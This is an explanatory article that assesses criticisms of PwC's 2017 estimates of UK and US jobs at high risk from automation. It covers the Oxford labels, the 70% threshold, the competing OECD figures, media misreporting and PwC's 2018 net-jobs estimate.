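# Criticisms of John Hawksworth's PwC estimates of jobs at risk from automation

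## What did PwC estimate, and how was it reported?

In March 2017 the accounting and consulting firm PwC estimated that around 30% of existing UK jobs, and 38% of US jobs, could be at high risk of automation by the early 2030s. John Hawksworth, then PwC's chief economist in the UK, produced the estimate with Richard Berriman, a machine learning specialist in the firm's data analytics practice. Economists, social scientists and bloggers have argued about these figures and similar studies ever since. Some critics say the method exaggerates how many jobs machines could do. Others say the figures leave out the jobs that automation creates, or doubt the early 2030s date. A few think the estimates are too low.

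Much of this argument depends on what PwC claimed, which was narrower than many of the headlines suggested. PwC published the article, *Will robots steal our jobs?* (2017), on 24 March in its *UK Economic Outlook*, which Hawksworth edited and which came out three times a year. Hawksworth's *How might smart automation impact on gender differences in the labour market* (2017), published the following month, explained that each edition carried two longer research pieces on topical issues for business and government. Automation was one of the two topics for March.

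### The Oxford study behind the estimate

Hawksworth and Berriman based PwC's figures on scores from a 2013 study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, who estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerisation. Brown, Lloyd and Souto-Otero (2018), social scientists at Cardiff University, quote the Oxford procedure at length in *The Prospects for Skills and Employment in an Age of Digital Disruption*. Frey and Osborne drew on a workshop with machine learning researchers and took 70 occupations from O*NET, a database of job descriptions developed for the US Department of Labor. For each occupation, they considered whether state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could perform the listed tasks, given enough data. They gave an occupation a 1 only if they thought all its tasks could be automated, and otherwise a 0. They labelled only the occupations they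 felt most confident about.

An algorithm then extended the 70 labels to 702 occupations. O*NET also rates how much perception and manipulation, creativity and social intelligence an occupation demands, and Frey and Osborne expected these demands to make automation harder. The algorithm learned from the 70 labelled occupations how these ratings relate to a label of 1 or 0, then used that pattern to give every occupation a probability of computerisation. The estimate is occupation-based, so every job in an occupation gets the same risk, whatever tasks the worker does.

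A task-based estimate allows the risk to differ between jobs in the same occupation, depending on what each worker does. In a 2016 working paper for the OECD, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used this method and estimated that only 9% of US jobs were at high risk. Their data came from PIAAC, the OECD's survey of adult skills, which records individual workers' tasks. Hawksworth and Berriman used the same survey and the same Oxford scores, but trained their own algorithm on workers' tasks and on characteristics such as education, and estimated 38%.

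In all three studies, a job is at "high risk" if its estimated probability of being automatable is 70% or more. PwC says in a footnote that it adopted this threshold from the two earlier studies for comparability. The headline figures give the share of jobs at or above the threshold, not the share that machines are expected to take. If ten jobs each had a 60% chance of being automatable, none would count towards the headline figure, although on average six would be automatable. If each had a 75% chance, all ten would count, although on average two or three would not be automatable.

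In the Oxford study, Frey and Osborne wrote of an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two". Hawksworth and Berriman turned this into the early 2030s, which they described as an assumed timescale in line with that study. Their algorithm estimated which jobs were automatable but not when they would be automated.

### The results

| Group | Share of jobs at high risk of automation |
|---|---|
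| United States | 38% |
| Germany | 35% |
| United Kingdom | 30% |
| Japan | 21% |
| UK transport and storage | 56% |
| UK manufacturing | 46% |
| UK wholesale and retail | 44% |
| UK health and social work | 17% |
| UK workers with GCSEs (school exams taken at 16) or less | 46% |
| UK graduates | 12% |

Among individual workers, risk varied most with education, which also explained much of the difference between countries. The UK and the US have a similar mix of industries, so nearly all of the gap between the UK's 30% and the US's 38% came from differences within industries. Finance was the most striking case, with 61% of US jobs at high risk against 32% in the UK. PwC attributed this to the many American finance workers in domestic retail banking, whose jobs are more routine and require less education than those of international bankers in the City of London.

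The 30% estimate comes to 10.4 million jobs when applied to the number of UK jobs in 2016. That figure soon became famous, but Hawksworth and Berriman gave it only in a table and a chart. In the text, they wrote of "several million" jobs and introduced the calculation as an illustration. They also named transport and storage as the most exposed sector, although water, sewage and waste management is higher in the same table, at 62.6%, with only 0.6% of employment. The trade magazine Logistics Manager followed the table and ranked transport second.

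### The printed caveats

Three of the seven key points on the article's first page are qualifications. Some of the jobs at high risk may not be automated, for economic, legal and regulatory reasons. New technologies will create some new kinds of job, and the wealth they generate will support more jobs of existing kinds. The net effect on total employment is therefore "unclear".

PwC qualified the estimates again directly after the headline results. It said the figures describe the *potential* impact of automation, based on what the authors anticipated AI and robots would be able to do by the early 2030s, and that the pace of technological advance was itself uncertain. The figures therefore concern technical feasibility, meaning whether machines could do a job, leaving aside cost, law and whether employers would choose to use them. PwC also said that any job losses were "likely to be offset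 by job gains elsewhere", and that the long-term net effect could be positive or negative. It added that readers "should never lose sight of these two key caveats". A later section details the obstacles to automation, including the price of robots relative to cheap labour and the question of who pays when a driverless car crashes.

It is therefore hard to argue that PwC hid the caveats, but two weaker complaints have some merit. The first is that PwC put a number on the risk but not on the caveats, and a precise figure usually makes the headline ahead of an imprecise warning. Hawksworth and Berriman admitted that the caveats were much harder to quantify, and PwC did not publish a central estimate of the net effect on UK jobs, which it judged broadly neutral, until July 2018 (PwC, 2018).

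The other complaint is about wording. The authors defined their figure as a share of jobs that machines could do, but then called the same jobs "potential job losses", and at one point weighed the gains from new kinds of work against "around 30% potential job losses". A job that a machine could do has not necessarily been lost, and journalists could easily miss the difference when the article itself blurs it. The title, which refers to robots stealing jobs, made this confusion more likely.

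### From "could" to "will"

PwC's press release was, if anything, more careful than the article. In its headline, reproduced in the Futures Centre's *Up to 30% of existing UK jobs could be impacted by automation*, PwC added that the impact "should be offset by job gains elsewhere in economy". The Futures Centre, a website that collects signals of social change, introduced the headline with the words "at high risk of being eliminated".

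Several outlets went further and turned PwC's statement about risk into a forecast of job losses, which PwC had not made. Blake wrote in *Robots to take over 'nearly half' of UK manufacturing jobs by 2030*, for the Institution of Mechanical Engineers, that up to 30% of UK jobs "will be done by robots and Artificial Intelligence". The financial news service Sharecast ran the headline *Robots to replace 30% of UK jobs over next two decades*, and the property news site Bisnow ran *Robots Poised To Eliminate 38% Of American Jobs*. In *AI Robots Will Take Some Jobs, But They’ll Create New Ones* (2017), the trade site AI Business reported PwC as claiming that millions of UK workers "will lose their jobs to AI". TechRadar wrote under the headline *Robots and AI will have a huge impact on UK jobs by 2030* that automation "will snaffle 30% of jobs". Even Chace, an author on AI who called the analysis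 thorough and intelligent and disclosed that PwC was an occasional client, told readers that PwC "expects automation to cause the loss of around 38% of US jobs".

Many of these articles include the caveats further down. Sharecast's story quotes two of them almost in full, though they contradict its headline. Blake's article reports PwC's point that many jobs will change rather than disappear. *Robots Seen Taking 30 Percent of UK Jobs* (2017), from the Indonesian magazine Tempo, also follows its alarming headline with a sentence explaining that the result need not mean less employment.

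Articles with cautious headlines could also be careless. *Robots Could Steal 40% of U.S. Jobs by 2030* (Jenkins, 2017), published in *Fortune*, kept the "could" but rounded 38% up and left out both the obstacles to automation and the offsetting jobs. It also illustrated the American risk with figures for British industries, giving 56% for transport and storage when the American figure was 76%.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Will US workers lose jobs to robots?* described PwC as "predicting" the threat to 38% of jobs, and its headline included the answer "report says yes". But the article also included a useful qualification from Hawksworth. He said that a robot that could technically replace a worker is not always "economically attractive", and that the level of automation will depend on what robots cost and how productive they are compared with people. ITPro's *30% of UK jobs at risk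 of automation by 2030* included the same remark, along with his observation that UK employment was at its highest rate since records began in 1971.

Other newsrooms did better, including caveats that were available to any reporter. The BBC's *Robots to affect up to 30% of UK jobs, says PwC* says robots "could affect" jobs and explains in its second sentence that some occupations would change rather than disappear. The Los Angeles Times' *Robots could take over 38% of U.S. jobs within about 15 years* (2017) covers maintenance costs, accident liability and new jobs in healthcare. In CNN's *U.S. workers face higher risk of being replaced by robots. Here's why*, Petroff (2017) kept the words "high risk" and reported that Hawksworth expected a "restructuring of the jobs market".

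In the best-known British version, *The Guardian* reported on the day of publication that more than 10 million UK workers were "at high risk of being replaced by robots within 15 years", in a sentence that Brown and colleagues quote. The newspaper described a risk, not a forecast, but it made the illustrative figure from PwC's table its main point and wrote about people being replaced instead of jobs that machines could do.

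### Was it marketing?

David Timoney, who writes the blog *From Arse to Elbow*, responded within hours. In *They Took Our Jobs* (2017), he argued that the article was "little more than a marketing exercise" meant to win the firm publicity, and that its "speculative estimates" could not be relied on much. He said PwC had rehashed the Oxford and OECD studies, chosen a number between theirs, and passed off a weighted model as machine learning.

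The marketing charge is about PwC's motive, which readers can't determine from the article. PwC did have a commercial interest. In April 2017 Hawksworth described automation as a topic "of great interest for PwC and its clients" and promised more research on it. But a firm that only wanted attention had little reason to print a technical annex or to publish an estimate lower than the Oxford figure. A firm can also publish a sound estimate for self-interested reasons, so the charge is a reason to check the number but doesn't show that it is wrong.

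Some of Timoney's technical points are stronger than others. PwC did not simply take the midpoint of the earlier studies' estimates. For the US, the midpoint of 47% and 9% is 28%, ten percentage points below PwC's figure. The annex mentions the US Census Bureau only as the source of the tables that match one system of occupation codes to another, so Timoney was wrong to suppose that PwC mixed in census data. PwC's algorithm learns from examples to predict which jobs can be automated, which is machine learning by any ordinary definition.

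A better objection is that PwC's algorithm learned to predict the scores Frey and Osborne had published in 2013, which were based on 70 hand-made labels. PwC added detail about workers and their tasks, but no new judgement of what machines can do. It also did not name the type of algorithm, list all its inputs or publish its accuracy, so outsiders have little to check.

The description of the estimates as "speculative" is better supported. Hawksworth and Berriman wrote that their figures for construction would prove reliable only with "major advances in mobile robotics by the early 2030s". Timoney's main reason for distrust was that studies of this kind pay too little attention to how regulation, employment rights and social habits shape the way technology enters the workplace. This is unfair to the article as a whole, which discussed legal and economic barriers at some length, but it is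 correct about the 30% estimate, because the calculation included none of those barriers.

### Headlines and policy

Brown and colleagues made a similar case against the literature as a whole. They presented the *Guardian* sentence as an example of commentary that draws on Frey and Osborne, along with headlines from the *Telegraph*, the *Metro* and the *Express*, including a warning that society "may COLLAPSE". The date and the 10 million figure suggest that the *Guardian*'s immediate source was PwC, though the sentence does trace back to Frey and Osborne's Oxford study. Brown and colleagues argued that official bodies had also added to the alarm. In 2015 Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England had spoken of up to 15 million UK jobs at risk, and a House of Lords committee had warned of a "tsunami of technological change".

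They concluded that high-profile reports of this sort make for eye-catching headlines and poor policy, because people in firms and governments decide how to use a technology and most of the studies leave those decisions out. They were criticizing these studies as a group, so applying the criticism to PwC is an inference. The criticism fits the 30% figure much better than it fits the article around it, which calls for spending on training and does not claim that the outcome is fixed.

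In 2019 the House of Commons business committee concluded that Britain had too few robots in its workplaces, according to The Independent's *Future of work*. Government departments still drew on PwC's work. The Department for Education's *Impact of AI on UK Jobs and Training* cites the firm's 2018 follow-up, which spread the 30% over three waves ending in the mid-2030s. The business department commissioned a new estimate from PwC, published in 2021 as the UK government's *The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on UK Employment*. For that study PwC trained its model on the judgments of a new expert workshop rather than the Oxford labels it had used before. The workshop, held in July 2019, assessed a broad range of occupations over 5, 10 and 20 years.

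## Why did similar studies range from 9% to 47%?

PwC's 2017 estimate used the same 70 expert labels of what machines can do as the studies it disagreed with. Most of the gap between 9% and 47% of US jobs therefore comes from statistical choices rather than different views of technology. One of those choices is to count a job as high risk only if its estimated probability of automation is above 70%, which can turn modest differences between models into large differences in the headline figures.

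The 9% comes from *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016). *Automation, skills use and training* (Nedelkoska and Quintini, 2018) gives another task-based estimate for the OECD, covering 32 countries. The consultancy McKinsey published an assessment in 2017, and the RSA, a British charity that works on social and economic policy, compared it with other estimates that year.

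| Study | Estimate | Whose judgement of what machines can do |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne (2013) | 47% of US jobs at high risk | Oxford workshop |
| PwC (2017) | 38% of US jobs at high risk | Oxford workshop |
| Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018) | 14% of jobs at high risk, on average across 32 countries | Oxford workshop |
| Arntz and colleagues (2016) | 9% of US jobs at high risk | Oxford workshop |
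| McKinsey (2017) | Under 5% of occupations fully automatable | McKinsey's own experts |

### One set of labels

Both PwC and Arntz and colleagues trained their models on the occupation scores that Frey and Osborne had derived from the labels. Nedelkoska and Quintini trained theirs on the labels themselves, according to *Making Sense of Predictions About New Technologies and Jobs in Developing Countries* (Lippolis, 2019). They used data on Canadian workers because Canada's PIAAC sample has unusually detailed occupation codes, as Quintini explained in a conference talk, *Automation, Skills Use and Training* (2019).

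Any mistake in the labels therefore passes into all four estimates. Wolters (2020), in *Robots, Automation, and Employment*, a review for an MIT task force, gave reasons to expect mistakes. Frey and Osborne's scores put airline pilots at 18% and industrial truck operators at 93%, although aircraft already fly mostly on autopilot and work in a far more orderly environment than trucks do. The experts also assumed that enough data would be available for each occupation, which may not be true for many of them. Wolters made these points about Frey and Osborne and the OECD studies, but the shared scores suggest that they apply equally to PwC's 2017 estimate.

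### What the 70% line does

Ten jobs with an average automation risk of 50% could produce a headline figure of 50% or zero, depending on how the risk is distributed. If five jobs have a risk of 90% and five a risk of 10%, half are at high risk. If all ten have a risk of 50%, none are. On average, five of the ten jobs are automatable in both cases.

The published estimates differ in much this way. Frey and Osborne's scores cluster at the two ends of the scale, while the OECD's cluster in the middle. Frontier Economics (2018), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Work*, an evidence review for the Royal Society and the British Academy, reported that Frey and Osborne put 33% of US workers at low risk, meaning a risk of 30% or less. Nedelkoska and Quintini's OECD study put 26% of workers across 32 countries in that group. About 20% of workers fall between low and high risk in Frey and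 Osborne's study, compared with 60% in the OECD's. The two studies cover different countries, but they mainly disagree about whether a large group of jobs belongs just below the high-risk threshold or well above it.

Osborne and Frey (2018) made this point themselves in *Automation and the future of work*, a reply to the lower estimates. The median job in the OECD study had a 48% probability of being automatable. The study's headline figure counted the 14% of jobs with a risk above 70%, but another 32% had a risk between 50% and 70%, so a 50% line would have raised the figure to 46%. Similarly, the Arntz study put only 9% of US jobs above the 70% line, but the mean risk across all jobs was 38%.

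Nedelkoska and Quintini re-ran their estimates with different national surveys for Germany and the UK, and Frontier Economics reported the results. The share of jobs at high risk rose from 18% to 33% in Germany and fell from 12% to 3% in the UK, but average risk did not change. The share of jobs at high risk is therefore a poor basis for comparing studies, and PwC's 30% and 38% are both shares of this kind.

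### Inside PwC's annex

The line magnifies differences between models but doesn't explain them. Arntz and colleagues attributed them to variation in what people in the same occupation do. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping and accounting clerks a 98% risk, but only 24% of these clerks do neither group work nor face-to-face work. Retail salespeople had a 92% risk, but only 4% do neither. Many jobs in occupations rated high-risk therefore include something that machines do badly.

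PwC accepted this in principle but thought that Arntz and colleagues had greatly exaggerated its effect. Berriman and Hawksworth first rebuilt the Arntz model, which had to match workers to automation scores. PIAAC records American workers' occupations only in broad groups, while Frey and Osborne scored 702 narrow ones, so each worker matches several scores. Arntz and colleagues made one copy of the worker for each score and gave the copies weights adding up to one. They then fitted a model to predict the score from the worker's tasks and other characteristics, gave more weight to the copies whose scores were closest to the prediction, and repeated both steps until the weights settled. PwC followed the same procedure and got the same distribution of risk.

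Next, PwC ran the procedure with three different sets of inputs, or "features", and the model's performance improved from the first set to the third. As it improved, the predictions moved away from the middle of the scale and towards the two-humped shape of Frey and Osborne's scores, so more jobs crossed the 70% line. PwC concluded that the low share of high-risk jobs in the Arntz study was "an artefact of their predictive model".

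For its own estimate, PwC used the Arntz procedure only to set the weights and built a separate, more powerful algorithm to predict risk. It trained this algorithm on American data, recalibrated it, and applied it to the other countries.

PwC's complaint is statistically plausible. A model with no useful information can do no better than predict the average score for everybody. If that average is below 70%, the model will put no jobs at high risk, however many there really are. Better information spreads the predictions out, so a weak model will tend to undercount jobs at both ends of the scale. Some of the drop from 47% to 9% could come from weak prediction rather than the variety of people's tasks.

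The Arntz model was fairly detailed, with more than 40 inputs. Arntz and colleagues also tried leaving some of them out. Three of their four versions gave very similar results, and only the one without educational job requirements and the type of pay differed noticeably. PwC did not say whether any of its three feature sets matched theirs, so it is hard to tell how much of the 9% estimate PwC's explanation accounts for.

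### What a better fit can show

A more serious limitation of PwC's argument is that its model was trained to predict Frey and Osborne's scores, which are the same for every job in an occupation. A model that predicted those scores perfectly would reproduce Frey and Osborne's results, including the assumption of equal risk within an occupation that Arntz and colleagues had set out to remove. It is therefore unsurprising that the estimates moved towards Frey and Osborne's as the fit improved.

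The RSA gives the example of sales assistants at Selfridges, an upmarket department store, who spend more time persuading customers than those at the supermarket Tesco. If one model gives both assistants a risk of 92%, while another gives 92% at Tesco and 60% at Selfridges, the first matches Frey and Osborne's score for retail salespeople exactly. But if persuasion does protect a job, the second model is more accurate, and PwC's test would still rate it lower because it departs from that score.

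So the annex gives some reason to think that the Arntz model lost information in the original scores. It does not show that 38% of jobs are automatable, or even that 38% is nearer the truth than 9%. To show either, PwC would have needed evidence on individual jobs that machines had or had not taken over. PwC also did not say whether it measured performance on data held back from training. If it used the training data instead, some improvement was almost guaranteed, because extra inputs nearly always help a model fit the data it was trained on.

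Osborne and Frey improved the test by hiding some of the 70 labels from their model and having it predict them. They reported that it did so more accurately than the OECD's model, and in their view this was the only reasonable way to choose between the two. But when the experts labelled waiters as not automatable and the algorithm classified them as automatable, Osborne and Frey accepted the algorithm's classification, citing a restaurant chain that had opened without waiters. If the labels can be wrong, the model that predicts them more accurately is not necessarily the better one.

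Their other argument supports PwC more. They doubted that truck drivers or cashiers differ enough from one another to lower the estimate from 47% to 14%, and they expected firms to simplify work so that machines could do it. Farm labourers in 1900 did somewhat different tasks depending on soil and weather, but nearly all of those in the developed world ended up with tractors. A task-based estimate assumes that work stays divided as it is today. If a shop can leave all the persuading to a few specialists, the other assistants' jobs become easier to automate than the Arntz study estimated.

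In *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (2017), published some months after PwC's article, Arntz and colleagues again found that 9% of US jobs were at high risk. The abstract doesn't mention PwC or the criticism that the figure is an artefact. It describes a fall "from 38 % to 9 %", which caused some confusion. Reason's *Good News* reported that robots would steal "only 9 percent of jobs, not 38 percent" and cited PwC's 38%. But the 38% in the abstract comes from Frey and Osborne's occupation-based approach, as an article for the think tank Policy Network makes clear.

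PwC presented its 38% as evidence that workers' tasks reduce the risk "somewhat" from Frey and Osborne's 47%. But if the occupation-based approach already gives 38% with the survey data, then PwC's attention to tasks may not have reduced the American figure at all, and the change of data may account for the whole difference. This is an inference from two separate studies, whose samples and matching may differ. PwC could have settled the question by publishing the occupation-based percentage for its own data, but its annex gives only a curve.

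### Objections that name PwC

Frontier Economics criticised PwC for not saying which features were in each of its three sets. This matters because the choice of features greatly changes the estimate of how many jobs are at high risk. Frontier Economics also criticised the literature as a whole, though more mildly, for reporting too little about how results depend on modelling choices.

It also compared PwC's country rankings, which had expanded to 29 countries by 2018, with those in Nedelkoska and Quintini's OECD study. The rankings differed even though both teams had used the same survey and the same original labels. Greece and Japan were among the lowest-risk countries in PwC's results but among the highest-risk in the OECD's. The United States was near the top for risk in PwC's results and near the bottom in the OECD's.

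This is a bigger problem for PwC than the dispute over levels. The finding that American jobs are more exposed than British or Japanese ones could hold even if the 38% were only a rough guide, but it is doubtful if a different model reverses the order. The Arntz study only partly supports PwC's ranking. It also gave Japan a low figure, 7%, but put the US, at 9%, slightly below the UK.

Lippolis, writing for an Oxford-based commission on technology and development, made a more fundamental objection to the method. The Oxford experts had labelled occupations from standard descriptions. PwC and the OECD teams applied those labels to individual workers, each with a particular mix of tasks, and nobody knows whether the experts would have given each worker the same label. On this view, the models describe the sort of people who work in occupations the experts thought automatable, not which tasks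 make a job automatable.

The objection is strong, and it applies to the 9% estimate as much as to the 38%. Arntz and colleagues wanted to know how risk varies within an occupation, but they had no labels that varied within one. They had to assume that whatever separates a safe occupation from a risky one also separates a safe job from a risky job in the same occupation. That is plausible for some tasks, such as negotiating, but it is still a guess, and PwC made it too.

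Lippolis also criticised the "seamless projection" of results from one country onto others. PwC used data on American workers to estimate how automation risk varies with tasks and education, then applied the pattern to other countries. Arntz and colleagues had done the same, stating openly that they assumed workers with the same tasks face the same risk in every country. Hawksworth and Berriman discussed differences between countries at length, but their comparisons were always based on the American pattern. The UK estimate of 30% is therefore less reliable than the US estimate of 38%, which does not depend on this projection.

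### Should a worker's education count?

Osborne and Frey also objected that the Arntz study included workers' sex, age, education and income among its inputs. By this logic, they wrote, a female taxi driver with a PhD is less likely to lose her job to a self-driving car than a man who has driven for decades. They had found that people in exposed jobs tend to be less educated and worse paid, but Arntz and colleagues treated those outcomes as causes of exposure.

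The coefficients in the Arntz study imply that being a woman lowers a 50% risk estimate only to about 49%, while having a degree instead of the lowest level of schooling lowers it to about 38%. The taxi driver in the joke would therefore get a lower estimate mostly because of her PhD.

Osborne and Frey did not mention PwC, but their objection seems to apply to it. PwC listed "the education and training levels required" among the worker characteristics in its algorithm. A required qualification is arguably a fact about the job, but PwC explained the gap between American and British finance by the education of the people who work in it. British retail and health workers had broadly similar mixes of tasks, yet PwC put 44% of retail jobs at high risk and only 17% of health jobs. It attributed the difference mainly to education, as 33% of health workers had degrees, compared with 15% of retail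 workers.

PwC could reply that education reflects parts of a job that a survey of tasks misses. A nurse's qualification, for example, reflects judgement and responsibility that task descriptions such as "sharing information" or "working with hands" do not capture. This argument is reasonable for nurses, but it works badly for a graduate on a supermarket till, because the degree does not stop the shop from installing a self-service checkout.

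The objection also affects how to read PwC's finding that education matters most for individual workers. If the model included education, the gap between 12% of graduates and 46% of the least educated partly reflects graduates' tendency to work in occupations that Frey and Osborne scored as safe. The gap doesn't show that more education would make a given job harder to automate, though more education may well help a worker move to a safer job.

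Osborne and Frey suggested that leaving out demographic traits might explain why the OECD's 14% was higher than the Arntz study's 9%. But PwC used education and still arrived at 38%, which counts against this as a general explanation.

### Replacement or change?

McKinsey's estimate is the only one in the table that did not use the Oxford labels. Its researchers divided occupations into about 2,000 activities and used an algorithm trained on experts' assessments to rate each one for 18 capabilities, such as understanding language. Wolters found the account of this process "disappointingly vague", so McKinsey's figures are no easier to check, even though they don't depend on the Oxford workshop.

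McKinsey's figure of under 5% counts only occupations in which machines could do everything. The RSA noted that about 30% of jobs in McKinsey's model were at least 70% automatable, which looks very similar to PwC's result. The similarity is partly a coincidence, because McKinsey's 70% is the share of a job's activities that could be automated, leaving 30% for a person to do, while PwC's is the probability that the job is automatable.

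McKinsey also estimated how much work employers would automate by 2030. Frontier Economics reports its midpoint for the United States as 26% of working hours, with a low estimate of just under 5% and a high estimate of 44%. It labels the low estimate "early adoption" and the high one "late adoption", which must be reversed, since earlier adoption means more automation by 2030. McKinsey's assumptions about the speed of adoption produced about as wide a range as the disagreement over technical feasibility.

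In November 2025, Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported McKinsey's new estimate that existing technology could in theory automate 57% of US work hours, compared with about 46% of work in 2017. McKinsey said this was "not a forecast of job losses". PwC's 2017 figures still depend on a group of researchers' judgments from 2013 or earlier.

The RSA tried to reconcile the studies by counting jobs that would change greatly as well as jobs that might disappear. In the Arntz study, 10% of UK jobs had a risk of automation above 70%, and another 25% had a risk between 50% and 70%. The total of 35% matches the UK estimate from Frey and Osborne's method. The RSA concluded that the studies loosely agree that AI and robotics will significantly affect around 30% of jobs. The dispute is over whether machines will replace the people in those jobs or take over some of their tasks.

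This is a helpful way to think about the disagreement, but the agreement on 30% is less close than it sounds, because the same sum for the OECD study gives 46%. The RSA also read the Arntz percentages as shares of tasks, when they are estimated probabilities. A figure of 60% means that a job has an estimated 60% chance of being automatable, not that 60% of its tasks will be automated.

Researchers who assessed tasks directly found better evidence that machines would change jobs rather than replace them. Frontier Economics describes a 2018 study in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock had people on a crowdsourcing platform grade how suitable tasks were for machine learning. Nearly every occupation had some suitable tasks, but very few consisted almost entirely of suitable tasks. PwC's model could not have produced a finding like this, because the Oxford experts had no label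 for a job that machines would change but not replace.

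## Did the estimates neglect new jobs?

Even if machines took over all of the 30% of jobs that PwC estimated were at risk, total employment could fall, stay the same or rise, because the estimate leaves out the jobs that employers create in the meantime. Frontier Economics described at-risk studies as a group as estimates of AI's immediate effects and of "gross job losses", meaning losses before new jobs are counted.

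Gross job losses can be very different from the net change in employment. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) used US census data to compare job changes at new and existing firms as computers spread through the economy. Between 1982 and 1998, existing firms cut about 960,000 more jobs a year than they added. New firms added 2.78 million a year, so employment grew. The data do not show that computers caused either change, but a forecaster who looked only at existing firms would have wrongly predicted a fall in total employment.

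### How automation can create jobs

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a set of tasks that firms give to people or machines. Automation has a displacement effect, because machines take over tasks that people used to do. It also raises productivity, which makes products cheaper and people better off, so they buy more and firms need more workers for the remaining tasks. PwC calls this the income effect. Firms also create new tasks that people do better than machines, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect. *Technology and jobs* (2022), a systematic review, gives the example of computers, which created work in programming, maintenance and data management.

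These effects do not necessarily balance. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of US employment over three decades to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. The longer record is more encouraging, as Esposito and Zhang cite an estimate by David Autor and colleagues that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that were unknown in 1940. But PwC was looking only about fifteen years ahead, and many jobs created over eighty years would come too late to help someone who loses work in the first five.

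### What PwC said about new jobs in 2017

The caveats in PwC's 2017 article mentioned new types of work and extra spending as sources of jobs. Hawksworth and Carl Frey, co-author of the Oxford study, had estimated in PwC's *New job creation in the UK* (2015) that around 6% of UK workers in 2014 were in types of job that did not exist in 1990. The 2017 article gives the same figure for 2013. Hawksworth and Berriman expected 5% or more of UK jobs to be in new types of work related to AI and robotics by the 2030s, but acknowledged that this was probably "significantly less" than the potential losses.

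If all the high-risk jobs disappeared, extra spending would have to replace the other 25 percentage points, or five-sixths of the loss. Hawksworth and Berriman called this the more significant offset but did not estimate its size. They said history suggested that employment rates would end up broadly similar.

Even 5% looks optimistic given the 2015 study. Frey and Hawksworth found that new types of job made up 5.5% of UK employment in 2004, and that the share rose by only about half a percentage point over the next ten years. At that pace, it would rise by less than one point in another fifteen years. They concluded that digital technology was directly creating fewer jobs than earlier computer technology had, and noted that Facebook employed 7,185 people in 2013 while IBM employed around 430,000. They also said the indirect gains from extra wealth might be large.

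Some of this slowdown may come from the method. Frey and Hawksworth compared US lists of job titles and found that 948 of about 30,800 were new between 1990 and 2010. Since 71% of the titles for computer support specialists were new, they counted 71% of the workers in that occupation as having a new type of job. Their appendix describes using one set of percentages, based on the 2010 list, for all the years studied. The change from 2004 to 2014 would then show only workers moving between occupations and leave out any title that appeared after 2010.

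Esposito and Zhang report two estimates of the share of US work in 2000 that was new since 1990. Jeffrey Lin, whose research Frey and Hawksworth built on, put it at 4.4%, while Autor and colleagues' data give 11.4%. PwC's 5% could therefore be much too low. But even 11% would replace little more than a third of a 30% loss, so the argument still depends mainly on extra spending.

### The 2018 estimate

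In early 2018, before PwC had published a model comparing job losses with job gains, Hawksworth said in Computer Weekly's *UK risks unemployment rise unless people are reskilled for AI* that AI and robotics should generate "enough new jobs to broadly offset the potential job losses". That July, he and Yuval Fertig estimated in PwC's *What will be the net impact of AI and related technologies* (2018) that AI and related technologies would displace 7.0 million UK jobs between 2017 and 2037 and create 7.2 million.

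| Sector | Jobs created | Jobs displaced | Net change | Net change as share of 2017 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health and social work | 1,481,000 | 526,000 | +955,000 | +22% |
| Professional, scientific and technical | 1,025,000 | 541,000 | +484,000 | +16% |
| Wholesale and retail | 1,276,000 | 1,403,000 | −127,000 | −3% |
| Transport and storage | 296,000 | 683,000 | −387,000 | −22% |
| Manufacturing | 133,000 | 814,000 | −681,000 | −25% |
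| All sectors | 7,176,000 | 7,008,000 | +169,000 | 0% |

Hawksworth and Fertig estimated a displacement effect of 20% by multiplying the 30% of jobs at high risk by two-thirds, to allow for economic, legal, regulatory and organisational barriers. They called the reduction "reasonable" in light of PwC's earlier risk analysis, but did not show how they arrived at two-thirds. They also made no separate allowance for jobs with a risk of automation below 70%, some of which employers will presumably automate too.

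Hawksworth and Fertig based the income effect on a different PwC study, which had estimated that AI could raise UK GDP by around 10% by 2030. They expected the economy to grow by just under 2% a year and calculated that AI would account for 46% of that growth, or about 0.9% a year. They assumed that this share would hold until 2037 and that each 1% of extra output would bring 1% more jobs. Compounded over twenty years, that comes to roughly 20% more jobs.

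The weakest step in PwC's method is the link between output and jobs. Hawksworth and Fertig argued that the displacement effect already covers the labour that AI saves, so subtracting it again would be double counting. This is right for existing output but not for extra output, which also takes less labour to make. Suppose 100 workers make 100 units, and AI then allows 80 workers to make the same amount. If demand rises by 20%, firms need 96 workers, whereas PwC's method gives 100.

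Repeating this calculation with PwC's figures for each sector turns the gain of 0.2 million jobs into a loss of about 1.2 million. This check is rough, and PwC could reply that the extra demand within each sector will be for work that is harder to automate. Even a loss of that size, between 3% and 4% of jobs, would not be mass unemployment, so the correction weakens the claim of an exact balance more than it weakens PwC's general case.

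PwC's assumption that employers would automate two-thirds of the high-risk jobs matters more. If the number of jobs created stays the same, the UK loses a net 3.3 million jobs when employers automate all the high-risk jobs and gains 3.7 million when they automate only a third. These totals match the pessimistic and optimistic scenarios in the slides for PwC's *UK Economic Outlook* (2018), so changing this one assumption reproduces the whole published range. Gains and losses balance when employers automate about 68% of the high-risk jobs, and PwC assumed 67%. Its neutral answer therefore depends on a judgement for which it published little evidence, though this doesn't prove that PwC chose the fraction to get that answer.

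The assumed boost to GDP has a similar influence. PwC's *The net impact of AI and related technologies on jobs in China* estimated that AI would displace 26% of jobs, a larger share than in the UK, yet increase employment by 12%. PwC expected a much larger boost to the economy than in the UK, which would create jobs equal to 38% of existing employment.

### Would firms hire people?

Two days after PwC published the 2018 estimate, the futurist David Wood questioned its main assumptions in *Serious questions over PwC’s report on the impact of AI on jobs* (Wood, 2018). He praised PwC for setting out its reasoning clearly but asked why firms would meet new demand by hiring people when they could buy more machines. The income effect creates jobs only if people can still do things that machines cannot, and he doubted that this would remain true for two decades. As an example, a reader commented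 that his business was considering AI for its warehouse so that it could grow significantly without increasing its headcount.

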